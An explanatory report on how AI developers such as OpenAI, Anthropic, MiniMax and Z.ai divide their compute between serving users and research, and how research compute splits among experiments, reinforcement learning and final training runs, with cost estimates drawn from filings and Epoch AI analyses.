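# How AI developers split compute between serving users and expanding capability

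## What AI compute is used for, and the three choices in dividing it

Companies that develop AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, run them on specialised chips in large data centres. Compute means those chips' capacity to do calculations, or the amount of calculation they do. A developer uses part of its compute to serve customers, which earns money now, and part for research and training, which improves later models. It also decides how much to spend on getting more compute. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute from cloud companies, while DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs draw on the chips of their parent companies, Google and Meta.

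How developers divide compute affects users directly. In spring 2026, Anthropic's capacity fell behind demand, and paying customers ran into usage limits and outages, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Chips that the company kept for training could in principle have eased these problems. The division also helps determine how fast models improve, because research needs the same chips. People who forecast AI progress need a number for this division because growth models include the rate at which an economy reinvests its output in its own expansion. A higher rate means less to consume today and more later. Even if a model's equations are sound, using the wrong rate for AI developers will produce a wrong forecast.

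### What the chips do

A language model is a very long list of numbers called parameters. To run one, software turns text into numbers, multiplies them by the parameters in layer after layer, and calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). It picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next one. Running a trained model this way, for customers or inside the company, is called inference.

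Training starts with the same calculation, on text whose continuation is already known. The software compares the model's prediction with the real next token, works backwards through the layers to find how much each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it. This repeats over trillions of tokens. By a common rule of thumb, inference takes about two operations per parameter for each token and training takes about six, two for the prediction and four for the backward pass. Nearly all the operations in both are multiplications and additions on large grids of numbers, so the same chip can do either job.

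Training also involves a lot of inference. In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, the model produces many attempts at a problem, a grader scores them, and the software adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, and *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) describes the whole stage as inference-heavy. Developers also run finished models to write training data. It is therefore better to divide compute by whether it serves outside users than by whether it is used for training or inference. The serving share is the fraction of a developer's compute that runs models for outside users, paying or not. The research share is the fraction that goes to experiments, data generation, training and internal AI research work. For example, when a model writes code, the compute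 counts as serving if a customer requested the code and as research if an employee did.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, switches machines between serving users and training every day. It trained its V3 and R1 models on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, according to *How DeepSeek Did It*, and it also served users on H800s. By DeepSeek's own account, reprinted in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, all the service's machines run inference during the daytime peak, and some switch to research and training at night. Anthropic schedules training around peak hours, according to an unnamed source in the Axios report. It has also built software that assigns work to Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips across several clouds, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. SpaceX, which now owns the developer xAI, also rents compute to a competitor. According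 to its prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), it is training its Grok 5 model at its Colossus II site while renting capacity there and at the older Colossus site to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month.

A developer can't save an unused chip-hour for later, and a chip-hour spent answering customers can't also be used for training. The revenue a developer gives up by training depends on the time of day. At four in the morning, when few customers are awake, DeepSeek gives up little. The two uses conflict at peak hours, and at all hours for a developer with more demand than its chips can serve.

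Some chips cannot switch so easily. For years, a single design of Google's in-house AI chip, the TPU, handled both training and inference, Quartz (2026) reports. For the eighth generation, Vahdat's *Our eighth generation TPUs* announced two designs, the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference. Nvidia's Groq 3 LPU is also made for running models rather than training them, according to Techzine's *Nvidia's Groq 3 LPU targets agentic AI inference at GTC 2026* (2026). A developer settles part of its compute split when it orders inference chips, but only part, because research needs inference too. Those chips could still produce reinforcement-learning attempts or run internal coding agents.

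Contracts can also limit how developers divide their compute. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to other developers' models on their own clouds, and the developer may be unable to move those chips to research, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) points out. Including or excluding these chips changes the estimates of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute by around 10 to 25%.

### Three choices, three reinvestment rates

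A reinvestment rate is the fraction of current output used to raise future output. An AI developer makes at least three choices that fit this description, each dividing something different, though people often speak of a single rate.

The fleet split divides a developer's existing compute between serving and research. Output here is compute, and the reinvestment rate is the share used for research. A developer can change the split within hours. The two uses are partial substitutes, since extra training can make up for less inference. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* analyzes this tradeoff for a single model.

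The money split is between buildout, which means buying, leasing or constructing additional compute for future use, and everything else, including the bill for existing chips, salaries, marketing and cash in the bank. The reinvestment rate is buildout spending divided by revenue. It can exceed 100% because the money doesn't have to come from customers. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), the largest developers plan deployments that cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than their current profits. Decisions about this split take a year or more to affect the fleet. Anthropic, for example, typically contracts for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Strauss and O'Reilly's *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (2026).

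The split of compute between research and inference is easy to confuse with the split of spending between expanding the fleet and running it when both are given in dollars. Epoch AI breaks company spending down into research compute, inference compute, and staff and other costs. This shows the dollar value of the compute used for research and for inference, but not how much of the spending went to adding chips and how much to keeping existing ones running.

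The research split divides the research share among experiments, final training runs and AI research work. A final training run produces a released model. Experiments come before it and consist of testing ideas at various scales, generating synthetic data and training models that are never released. Denain and Wu found that final runs took a minority of research spending at all three companies they examined. In AI research work, the company's own models write code, design tests and analyse results for its researchers.

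By one reasonable convention, the final training run counts as output, since it turns known methods into a product, while experiments and AI research work count as reinvestment, since they improve the methods for later models. The reinvestment rate is then the fraction of research compute that goes to experiments and AI research work. This only roughly separates output from reinvestment, because a released model is also a research tool and some synthetic data goes straight into the next final run. But counting the final run as reinvestment too would make the rate 100% for every developer, so it couldn't be used to compare them.

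### An invented developer

Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute. It uses 40 to serve users and 60 for research. Of the 60, 36 go to experiments, 12 to final training runs and 12 to AI research work. Each unit costs $100 million a year to rent and run, so compute costs $10 billion a year. Customers pay $15 billion a year, and staff and other costs come to $2 billion. The company spends the remaining $3 billion on new chips at $300 million a unit, which buys 10 more units.

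| Choice | Goes to raise future output | Out of | Reinvestment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet split | 60 units of research | 100 units of compute | 60% |
| Money split | $3 billion of new chips | $15 billion of revenue | 20% |
| Research split | 48 units of experiments and AI research work | 60 units of research | 80% |

A reporter could correctly write that this company reinvests 60%, 20% or 80%, depending on the rate used. Knowing two of the rates isn't enough to calculate the third. If investors put in another $12 billion for chips, buildout rises to $15 billion and the money rate to 100%, but the other two rates don't change. If the head of research cancels half the experiments to make room for a larger final run, the research rate drops to 50%, with no effect on customers or the company's finances this year.

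Over time the choices do affect each other. Suppose the developer moves 20 units from research to serving for one year, and enough customers are waiting to buy the extra output at the old price. Revenue rises from $15 billion to $22.5 billion. If the company still spends 20% of revenue on chips, it adds 15 units instead of 10. When it returns to a 60% research share the next year, research has 69 units instead of 66. At three extra units a year, research would take nearly seven years to recover the 20 it lost. If the whole extra $7.5 billion goes into chips, the fleet grows by 35 units, research has 81 the next year, and it recovers the loss before the end of the second year of higher capacity. (These sums ignore the running cost of the new chips and the wait for delivery, both of which make the move less favorable.) Whether serving more users reduces or increases research compute over time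 therefore depends a great deal on how much of its revenue the developer spends on chips.

### Stocks, flows and units of measurement

The 100 units are a stock, a quantity that exists at a moment, while the $3 billion is a flow, a quantity per year. The stock can grow even when the flow is constant, because a developer that spends the same sum on new chips every year enlarges its fleet as long as it adds more than it retires. Flat spending could likewise enlarge the industry's total for years, as Epoch AI observes in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

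When spending on compute grows fast, a year's total understates how many chips a company is using at the end of that year. Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's chip use at the end of 2024 from press reports that the company spent $2.5 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. It fitted a growth curve to the two totals, which gave a spending rate of about $3.6 billion a year at the end of 2024. It then divided that rate by an assumed price of $1.95 per chip-hour and by the 8,760 hours in a year, and got about 209,000 H100-equivalents (one H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip). Using the 2024 total instead would have given about 146,000, nearly a third too low, because Anthropic was renting far more compute in December than in January.

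Chip sales also overstate how much compute is in use, because chips take time to install. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but only about 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two, according to the estimate in Epoch AI's essay on frontier labs. The $542 billion to $567 billion in commitments that Forlini found in Anthropic's prospectus includes agreements lasting from one to 20 years, so it makes little sense to compare the total with one year's revenue.

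Accounting can also distort the money rate. When a developer buys cloud services, it records the cost as the capacity becomes available. When it leases equipment directly, as Anthropic increasingly does, it treats the lease more like an investment and spreads the cost, as Strauss and O'Reilly explain. A company could switch from cloud services to leases, keep the same number of chips, and appear to have raised its money rate sharply.

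Shares also depend on whether one measures dollars, chips or calculations, partly because prices differ between contracts. Strauss and O'Reilly attribute much of Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 to $5 billion of short-term compute, priced well above its long-term contracts. If the invented developer had paid twice as much per unit for its 60 research units as for its 40 serving units, research would take 60% of the compute and 75% of the compute bill.

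Counting chips requires a common unit, since an Nvidia GB200 does far more than an Amazon Trainium2. Epoch AI compares the number of 8-bit operations per second on each chip's specification sheet with the H100's 1,979 trillion, which makes a GB200 worth about 2.5 H100-equivalents and a Trainium2 about two thirds of one. These are peak figures. In practice, chips spend time waiting for data, for each other and for engineers to restart failed jobs. Denain and Wu assume that the main stage of training achieves only 15 to 35% of the peak. Experiments tend to achieve less than final runs because they have more failed jobs, debugging and idle time between runs. Suppose the invented developer's final runs reach 30% of peak and the rest of its research reaches 15%. Final runs would then perform a third of the research calculations while occupying a fifth of the research chips. Most of what outsiders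 know about real developers' splits comes from filings and press reports, which give figures in dollars.

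## How developers have divided their compute

Research took about half of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025, about 60% of Anthropic's, and a far larger share at MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers. Anthropic's research share may have risen since. The company published the filing for its IPO (its first sale of shares to the public) in October 2026. In *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Downing (2026) interprets the filing as showing that most of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to research and less than a third to serving customers.

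The research shares below are research spending divided by research and serving spending together.

| Developer and period | Research | Serving | Research share | Source | Accounting choice that could move the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | Most of $6.8 billion | The rest | Over 50% | Epoch AI, from reported figures | Whether to count OpenAI models that Microsoft runs for its own customers |
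| OpenAI, 2025 | About $8 billion | About $8 billion | About 50% | Epoch AI, from reported figures | The same; counting them could lower the share to about 40% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% | Epoch AI, from press reports | Which costs the reported gross margin includes |
| Anthropic, January to June 2026 | Most of $8.9 billion | Under $3.0 billion | Over 50% | Downing, from the IPO filing | Whether free users count as customers |
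| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% | Epoch AI, from IPO documents | Whether to count open-weight models that others run |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% | Epoch AI, from IPO documents | The same |
| Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs, SpaceXAI | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None | Where the lab ends and its parent's other business begins |

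### OpenAI

OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024, most of it on research, according to Epoch AI. In 2025 it spent $16.3 billion, split about evenly between research and serving users. Although research's share fell, spending on it grew to about $8 billion, more than OpenAI's total compute spending in 2024.

The size of OpenAI's fleet is better established than the split. OpenAI has disclosed the electrical capacity of the data centres it uses, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimated which Nvidia chips made up each year's additions and how much power each type draws, and calculated that 1.9 gigawatts corresponds to about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. A second estimate, based on OpenAI's cloud spending and the price of a chip-hour, came to 1.64 million. The two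 methods agree less well for the end of 2024, at about 384,000 and 506,000. Half of the 2025 fleet would be close to 900,000 H100-equivalents for research, but the one-half share comes from the spending figures alone, and neither method of estimating the fleet tests it.

OpenAI's research and development expense is a poor guide to its research compute. Its audited accounts for 2025, which the journalist Ed Zitron made public, show costs of $34 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Epoch AI puts research and development at $19 billion, of which only about $8 billion paid for compute. The $19 billion is 56% of OpenAI's costs, but it includes salaries and other expenses unrelated to compute.

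Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers on chips it pays for, so OpenAI's compute bill leaves these chips out. Until 2026, OpenAI booked only 20% of the revenue from this service. In Epoch AI's high estimate, the chips are equal to about a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. If OpenAI uses 50 of its 100 units of compute for research, adding 25 units of Microsoft's serving lowers the research share from 50% to 40% (50 out of 125).

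These chips belong in an estimate of how much compute runs OpenAI's models for users, but not in an estimate of how OpenAI chose to divide its fleet, since OpenAI probably couldn't have moved them to research. The case for including them weakened in April 2026, when OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated their agreement and OpenAI stopped receiving any revenue from Microsoft's sales of OpenAI's models.

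### Anthropic in 2025

Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's split from reports in The Information, a technology news outlet. Anthropic expected revenue of $4.5 billion in 2025 at a reported gross margin of 40%, so serving customers cost the other 60%, or $2.7 billion. The Information also reported that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models, which Epoch AI took to be its research compute. Together, these make $6.8 billion, which matches the cloud bill that The Information reported for the year, but this is a weak check because all the numbers come from one outlet.

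Anthropic's IPO filing has since supplied better totals. Revenue was $4.585 billion, according to Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*. Compute and infrastructure reportedly cost $7.3 billion rather than $6.8 billion, according to TradeIdea's *The Compute Trap Behind AI Growth* (2026). This blog post is not a strong source, but its figure fits the rest of the filing. Sacra gives compute and infrastructure expense of $4.381 billion for the first nine months of 2025. Epoch AI's Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, found that this spending roughly quadruples each year, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A company whose spending grows steadily at that rate spends about 39% of each year's total in the last three months, so the nine-month figure implies about $7.2 billion for the whole of 2025.

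The extra $0.5 billion has little effect on the split. Research took 56% of the total if all of the extra money went to serving, and 63% if it all went to research. Some of it may have gone to neither, because a line called "compute and infrastructure" could include items that a cloud compute bill does not.

The gross margin is a larger source of doubt. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic paid the cloud companies that resell its Claude models $360 million in 2025 as their share of the revenue. If the reported 40% margin already deducts these payments, serving compute cost about $2.3 billion, and the research share on Epoch AI's original figures rises to 64%. The margin might also leave out the cost of free users, in which case serving cost more than $2.7 billion.

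Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic counts the full revenue from sales through the big cloud providers as its own and pays for the chips that serve those customers, so its compute bill includes that cost. Epoch AI estimates that serving those customers took roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. Leaving that compute out, as OpenAI's figures do, would raise Anthropic's research share from 60% to about 67%, compared with OpenAI's 50%. The gap between the two companies is therefore wider than the table shows.

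Anthropic still used less compute for research than OpenAI, because its fleet was smaller, but how much less is uncertain. Measured in dollars, Anthropic's research compute was about half of OpenAI's. Measured in chips, it was about four-fifths. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 (90% range 0.84 to 1.72 million), and the 60% used for research would be about 710,000, compared with OpenAI's 900,000. The chip estimate relies on an internal OpenAI memo that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, and OpenAI, as a competitor, has reasons to misstate that number. But the gap between the two measures could also have arisen without any misstatement. Anthropic's fleet may have grown mostly late in the year, which would raise the December chip count much more than the annual bill, and it uses many Amazon and Google chips, which cost less than Nvidia's.

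### Anthropic's filing and the 2026 split

Anthropic's IPO filing groups costs by what the company bought, so a single line covers compute and infrastructure for both serving customers and training models. Personnel costs are listed separately. *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that compute and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, when revenue was $16.286 billion. In the third quarter, the expense was $9.863 billion and revenue was $16.956 billion, according to Sacra.

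These expenses come to 55% and 58% of revenue. The six-month figure combines two very different quarters. Sacra reports that second-quarter revenue was 2.08 times compute and infrastructure expense, which puts the expense at about $5.6 billion and leaves about $3.4 billion for the first quarter. The expense therefore fell from 72% of revenue in the first quarter to 48% in the second. None of these percentages is a research share or a serving share, and Sacra warns against calculating a gross margin from them because the expense line includes spending on more than customers' requests.

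The estimate that serving took less than a third therefore can't come from the expense line alone. In the summary, Downing attributes the split to the filing but calls the serving part an estimate, without saying who made it. Downing also doesn't define "customers", which could mean everyone who uses Claude or only those who pay.

Revenue offers a rough check. Epoch AI's 2025 estimate put the cost of serving at 60 cents per dollar of revenue. At that rate, Anthropic would have spent $9.8 billion on serving in the first half of 2026, more than its whole compute bill. So the cost of serving per dollar of revenue must have fallen, whatever the split. If serving took less than a third of the bill, it cost under $3.0 billion, or about 18 cents per dollar of revenue, compared with 27 cents if it took half.

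Both would be steep drops from 60 cents, and revenue alone isn't enough to tell which is closer to the truth. Research likely took most of the compute, based on Downing's reading of the filing and the 2025 estimate, which reached the same conclusion before the filing was public. The claim that serving took under a third is less certain, mainly because the estimate may not include free users. If it covers only paying customers and free users took another tenth of the compute, the serving share could be as high as 43%.

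Anthropic's third-quarter bill would also be hard to divide because high-priced short-term compute made up about half of it, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026). If Anthropic rented the expensive chips because customers were waiting, its accountants could charge those chips' full price to serving, or they could charge serving and research the same average price for every chip. The first method would give serving a larger share of the bill even though the chips did the same work.

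In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Anthropic proposed that developers report how they allocate compute. Its first snapshot covers one week in July. Safety work took about 6% of research and development compute and research by AI agents about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Both figures are fractions of research and development compute, so they can't be used to calculate the share that went to serving users.

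### MiniMax and Z.ai

The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai have the clearest source. Both companies went public in January 2026 and had to publish detailed accounts, where Epoch AI found separate figures for research and inference compute. MiniMax spent $142 million on research compute and $38 million on inference in the first nine months of 2025. Z.ai spent $183 million on research compute and $9 million on inference in the first six months.

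MiniMax and Z.ai had few sales to support. MiniMax's revenue was $53 million over nine months, and Z.ai's was $27 million over six. A developer has to do a lot of research before it has a competitive model, whereas its serving costs depend on how many people use the model. A small developer can therefore spend a very high share of its compute budget on research and still spend far less on it than a large developer. At its rate in early 2025, Z.ai would have spent about $370 million a year on research compute, less than a twentieth of what OpenAI spent.

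Both companies also release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. When another company runs one on its own chips, the compute doesn't appear in the developer's accounts. The serving shares of 21% and 5% therefore include only what MiniMax and Z.ai paid to serve their own users, and total use of their models was higher.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI

There isn't enough public information to estimate a split for the remaining three large developers. Epoch AI has estimated only their total compute, and its estimates for Google and Meta are rough.

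Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that 3.4 million of them were running. Alphabet, Google's parent, has disclosed that about half of its machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud. That half includes businesses' use of Gemini, DeepMind's family of models, as well as chips rented to companies such as Anthropic. The other half includes DeepMind's research, Gemini for consumers, and AI for search and advertising. Epoch AI assumed that DeepMind's work took 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other, or 46% overall. It therefore estimated that DeepMind's work used 1.58 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.0 to 2.5 million.

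Two pieces of evidence suggest that research used a large part of DeepMind's compute, but they don't establish whether it used more than half. Alphabet reported $16.76 billion in 2025 for "Alphabet-level activities", an expense that is mostly shared AI research. Epoch AI treats this as weak evidence that DeepMind used about 1 million H100-equivalents for research. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training used roughly 40% of all Google's compute, which would be nearly 1.4 million H100-equivalents. These figures are 63% and 87% of Epoch AI's central estimate of DeepMind's total compute. But Epoch AI's range for that total is wide, and 1 million is about 40% of the high end and nearly all of the low end.

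Meta Superintelligence Labs had about 1.0 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 0.6 to 1.6 million. Analysts have estimated that about half of Meta's chips go to frontier AI and half to the systems that choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram. This estimate doesn't show how the lab divides its own half between research and serving. Alphabet's reported even split, between its cloud business and everything else, doesn't show research's share either. Of the three companies reported to split their compute evenly, only OpenAI splits it between research and serving.

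SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) is the reverse case, with a well-documented fleet but an unknown split. Most of its chips were in two data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, so Epoch AI could narrow its estimate of the total to between 551,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The older site, which Anthropic now rents, has around 300,000. Epoch AI assigns rented chips to the company that uses them, so these count as neither research nor serving for SpaceXAI. Counting them as serving because they earn money from outside customers would make SpaceXAI appear to have shifted heavily towards its users, even though Anthropic could be using some of them to train its next model.

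### Work that fits neither category neatly

Even a developer with complete records would have to decide how to classify some of its work. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every job that runs on their chips, sort the jobs into categories and publish the totals for an auditor to check. Its categories show which kinds of work don't fit a two-way split between serving users and expanding capability.

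Some compute is hard to assign to either serving users or expanding capability. One example is idle compute, which includes spare chips held ready for failures, machines that are down, and new racks not yet in use. The company pays for these chips, so a split by spending has to include them, while a split by jobs leaves them out. Another example is the classifiers that check customers' conversations for misuse. They run only because customers use the model, but they don't produce the answers customers pay for. Dean and Larsen also separate out the customer traffic that a developer later trains on. The same calculation answers a user and produces training data, so it belongs partly to each side.

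To illustrate the scheme, Dean and Larsen made up a disclosure for a developer that uses 19% of its compute to serve customers, 2% for customer traffic it later trains on, 4% for safeguard classifiers and 68% for research, and leaves 7% idle. Serving is 19% by the narrowest count. Adding the reused traffic and the classifiers raises it to 25%, and also excluding idle chips from the total raises it to 27%. The numbers are invented, but the gap between 19% and 27% is larger than the uncertainty that the filing's higher compute total adds to Anthropic's 2025 split.

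Dean and Larsen also count a developer's own use of its models separately from serving customers. If both were recorded as inference, the total would grow as developers used their own models more, even if customers received no more compute.

### Why two-thirds of all AI compute can go to inference

People often put inference at about two-thirds of all AI compute. That figure covers every company that uses AI chips, and most of those companies train no frontier models, so it is consistent with the leading developers using half or more of their own compute for research.

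Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI together used less than half of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Its central estimates for the five total about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the world total if about 16 million were running. Much of the rest probably goes to smaller language-model developers, companies that run open-weight models, makers of image, biology and robotics systems, and recommender systems, which Meta alone runs trillions of times a day.

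If the five developers have 38% of the world's compute and split it evenly between serving and research, their serving uses 19% of the world total. Inference would then have to take about 77% of everyone else's compute to reach two-thirds overall. If the five have half of the world's compute, that share rises to 83%. Both shares are plausible for companies that mostly run models, including many that run models someone else trained. Inference could therefore be two-thirds of the total while the leading developers spend half their compute on research, though the calculation doesn't show that it is.

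The definition of inference can also explain part of the difference. A developer might use 40% of its compute to serve outside users and 60% for research. If nearly half of the research compute generates reinforcement-learning attempts, produces synthetic data or runs internal agents, about two-thirds of the developer's total compute is used to run models. The developer could correctly report an inference share of 67% and a research share of 60% for the same month.

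The industry-wide split will depend more on the leading developers if they keep growing faster than everyone else. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock roughly tripled in 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and keep up that difference in growth, their share will double in two and a half years. If they also kept putting at least half of their compute into research, the share of the world's compute used for inference would fall, unless other companies shifted more of theirs to inference.

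## What the research share is spent on

A minority of a developer's research compute goes to the final training runs of the models it releases. In an Epoch AI study, Denain and Wu put these runs at 9.6% of research spending for OpenAI, 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai. The rest paid for experiments, generated data and models that the companies never released.

### Experiments at growing scale

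Before training a model, a developer has to choose its design, its data and many settings of the training software, and intuition is an unreliable guide. For example, *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), published by Hugging Face, a company that trains and hosts open models, reports that scientific papers can make small models worse, even though they look like excellent training text. Developers therefore train small models that differ in one respect and compare the results, a test called an ablation. Hugging Face's rule is to change a working recipe only after a test has shown that the change helps, and then to use the updated recipe in the next test.

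Small tests can mislead because some changes that help a small model don't help a large one. Developers therefore repeat promising tests at several model sizes, which Microsoft AI (2026) calls "ladders" in its report on its MAI-Thinking-1 model. Pretraining is the first stage of training, and the pretraining loss measures how poorly the model predicts text. The team can record this loss at each size and extend the trend to the size it plans to build. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026), describes loss as a way to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

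Some of this testing is using more compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among those that took significant resources to develop, the compute required doubled each year.

Kyutai, an open-science lab, logged 3,534 training runs while developing Moshi, a speech model with 7 billion parameters. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) uses those logs to break down the compute by purpose. Final runs took less than 4%, design and tuning 71%, and debugging and failed runs almost 14%. The other 11% went to safety analyses and to ablations that justified the design in the published paper. Nearly 89% of the compute went to 13% of the runs, and the many small tests used the rest.

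Novelty greatly reduced the final run's share of development compute. The final run accounted for about 15% of the compute used to develop Moshi's fairly standard language model, but only about 2.5% of the compute used for the main speech model, which had few precedents.

### Generated data and reinforcement learning

Developers also use research compute to run models that produce training data. Kyutai turned written conversation scripts into speech and trained Moshi on 20,000 hours of synthetic data to make it a useful assistant. Microsoft AI, by contrast, deliberately excluded text generated by language models from the 30 trillion tokens it used to pretrain MAI-Thinking-1. Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI group synthetic data with experiments, so they don't show how much compute went to synthetic data alone.

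Reinforcement learning produces training data continuously. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao et al., 2026) explains that the model has to write new attempts at a batch of problems after every update, because each update changes the model. With 500 problems and 16 attempts at each, every round takes 8,000 new attempts.

The model needs several attempts at each problem because it learns from the differences between them. In GRPO, a method developed by DeepSeek, each attempt's learning signal is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and 4 of 16 attempts are right. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets a signal of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are right,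 or all are wrong, every signal is zero and the model learns nothing from the compute spent on those attempts.

Writing the attempts usually takes most of the time. *RollPacker* (2025) reports that one workload spent 71% of its time writing attempts, 7% scoring them and 22% updating the parameters. Gholipour and colleagues measured 49% for writing when answers were fairly short and 58% when they were longer. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports more than 95% in tests with a limit of 32,000 tokens or more per answer. Some of that time is idle, because chips that finish short answers have to wait for the longest one.

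Writing attempts makes up a much smaller share of a run when measured by operations instead of time. As a rule of thumb, a model uses two operations per parameter to produce a token and six to train on it, so writing accounts for only a quarter of the operations when the software trains on every token. Writing takes a larger share of the time because the model produces one token at a time and the chips spend much of the process loading data from memory, a bottleneck that *SortedRL* (2026) also identifies. If the same chips did both jobs in RollPacker's example, they calculated about ten times more slowly when writing than when updating the model. The same run could be 25% inference by operations and 71% by time. Developers pay for chips by the hour, so time is the better measure of how they divide their compute.

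Reinforcement learning uses the same inference software as serving customers, but has different requirements. A customer can read an answer as soon as it is ready, whereas the next training update may have to wait for the slowest attempt in the batch. The token probabilities computed by the inference software must also match those computed by the training software, or the update will be distorted.

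### Final runs and models never released

A final run includes pretraining and later stages such as reinforcement learning. The later stages alone can add a lot of capability. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Looking only at pretraining would miss this progress and whatever Anthropic spent on it.

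Anthropic's final training runs have been smaller than many outsiders assumed. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). At $2 per H100-hour and 25% of the chip's peak speed, 10²⁶ operations would cost about $225 million. If research made up at least half of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026, as Downing's reading of the filing implies, it cost at least about $4.5 billion, enough for about 20 runs of that size.

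This comparison is rough. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that McCandlish's figure includes reinforcement learning, which uses chips less efficiently and so costs more per operation. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" allows for the largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more than 10²⁶.

Whether a run counts as final also depends on whether the company later releases the model. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chart of its pretraining losses includes three internal models, from August, September and November 2026, that it had not released by early December. If Anthropic releases one of them next year, its training will count as a final run. Otherwise the same compute will count as an experiment.

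### How Epoch AI estimated the share

Denain and Wu compared what each company spent on research compute with the estimated cost of training the models it released. A company pays for training some months before it releases a model, so they counted releases from a period that started and ended one quarter later than the spending.

| Company | Period of research spending | Research compute | Period of model releases | Final runs' share |
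|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | January to December 2024 | $5 billion | April 2024 to March 2025 | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | January to December 2025 | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | October 2024 to September 2025 | 12.3% |

For most models, they started from an estimate of the operations used in training and converted it to dollars:

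cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve. Denain and Wu assumed 15 to 35% for pretraining and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, then repeated the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn at random. For reinforcement learning, their main text gives a utilisation of 5 to 20%, but their appendix gives 1 to 10%. Each operation is about three times as expensive at the middle of the appendix's range as at the middle of the main text's.

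OpenAI's $5 billion comes from documents the company showed investors in September 2024, so part of it is a projection. According to Epoch AI, press reports on the documents gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so it doubled the $1 billion. Final runs would be about 12% of the total if the cost had not been spread, and about 8% if it had been spread over three years.

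The estimated cost of OpenAI's final runs depends mostly on one model, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI assumed that training it took 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. The middle of these ranges gives a cost of about $390 million, out of roughly $480 million for all the final runs. At the top of every range, including the range of prices, GPT-4.5 alone would have cost about $1.2 billion, still less than a quarter of OpenAI's spending on research compute.

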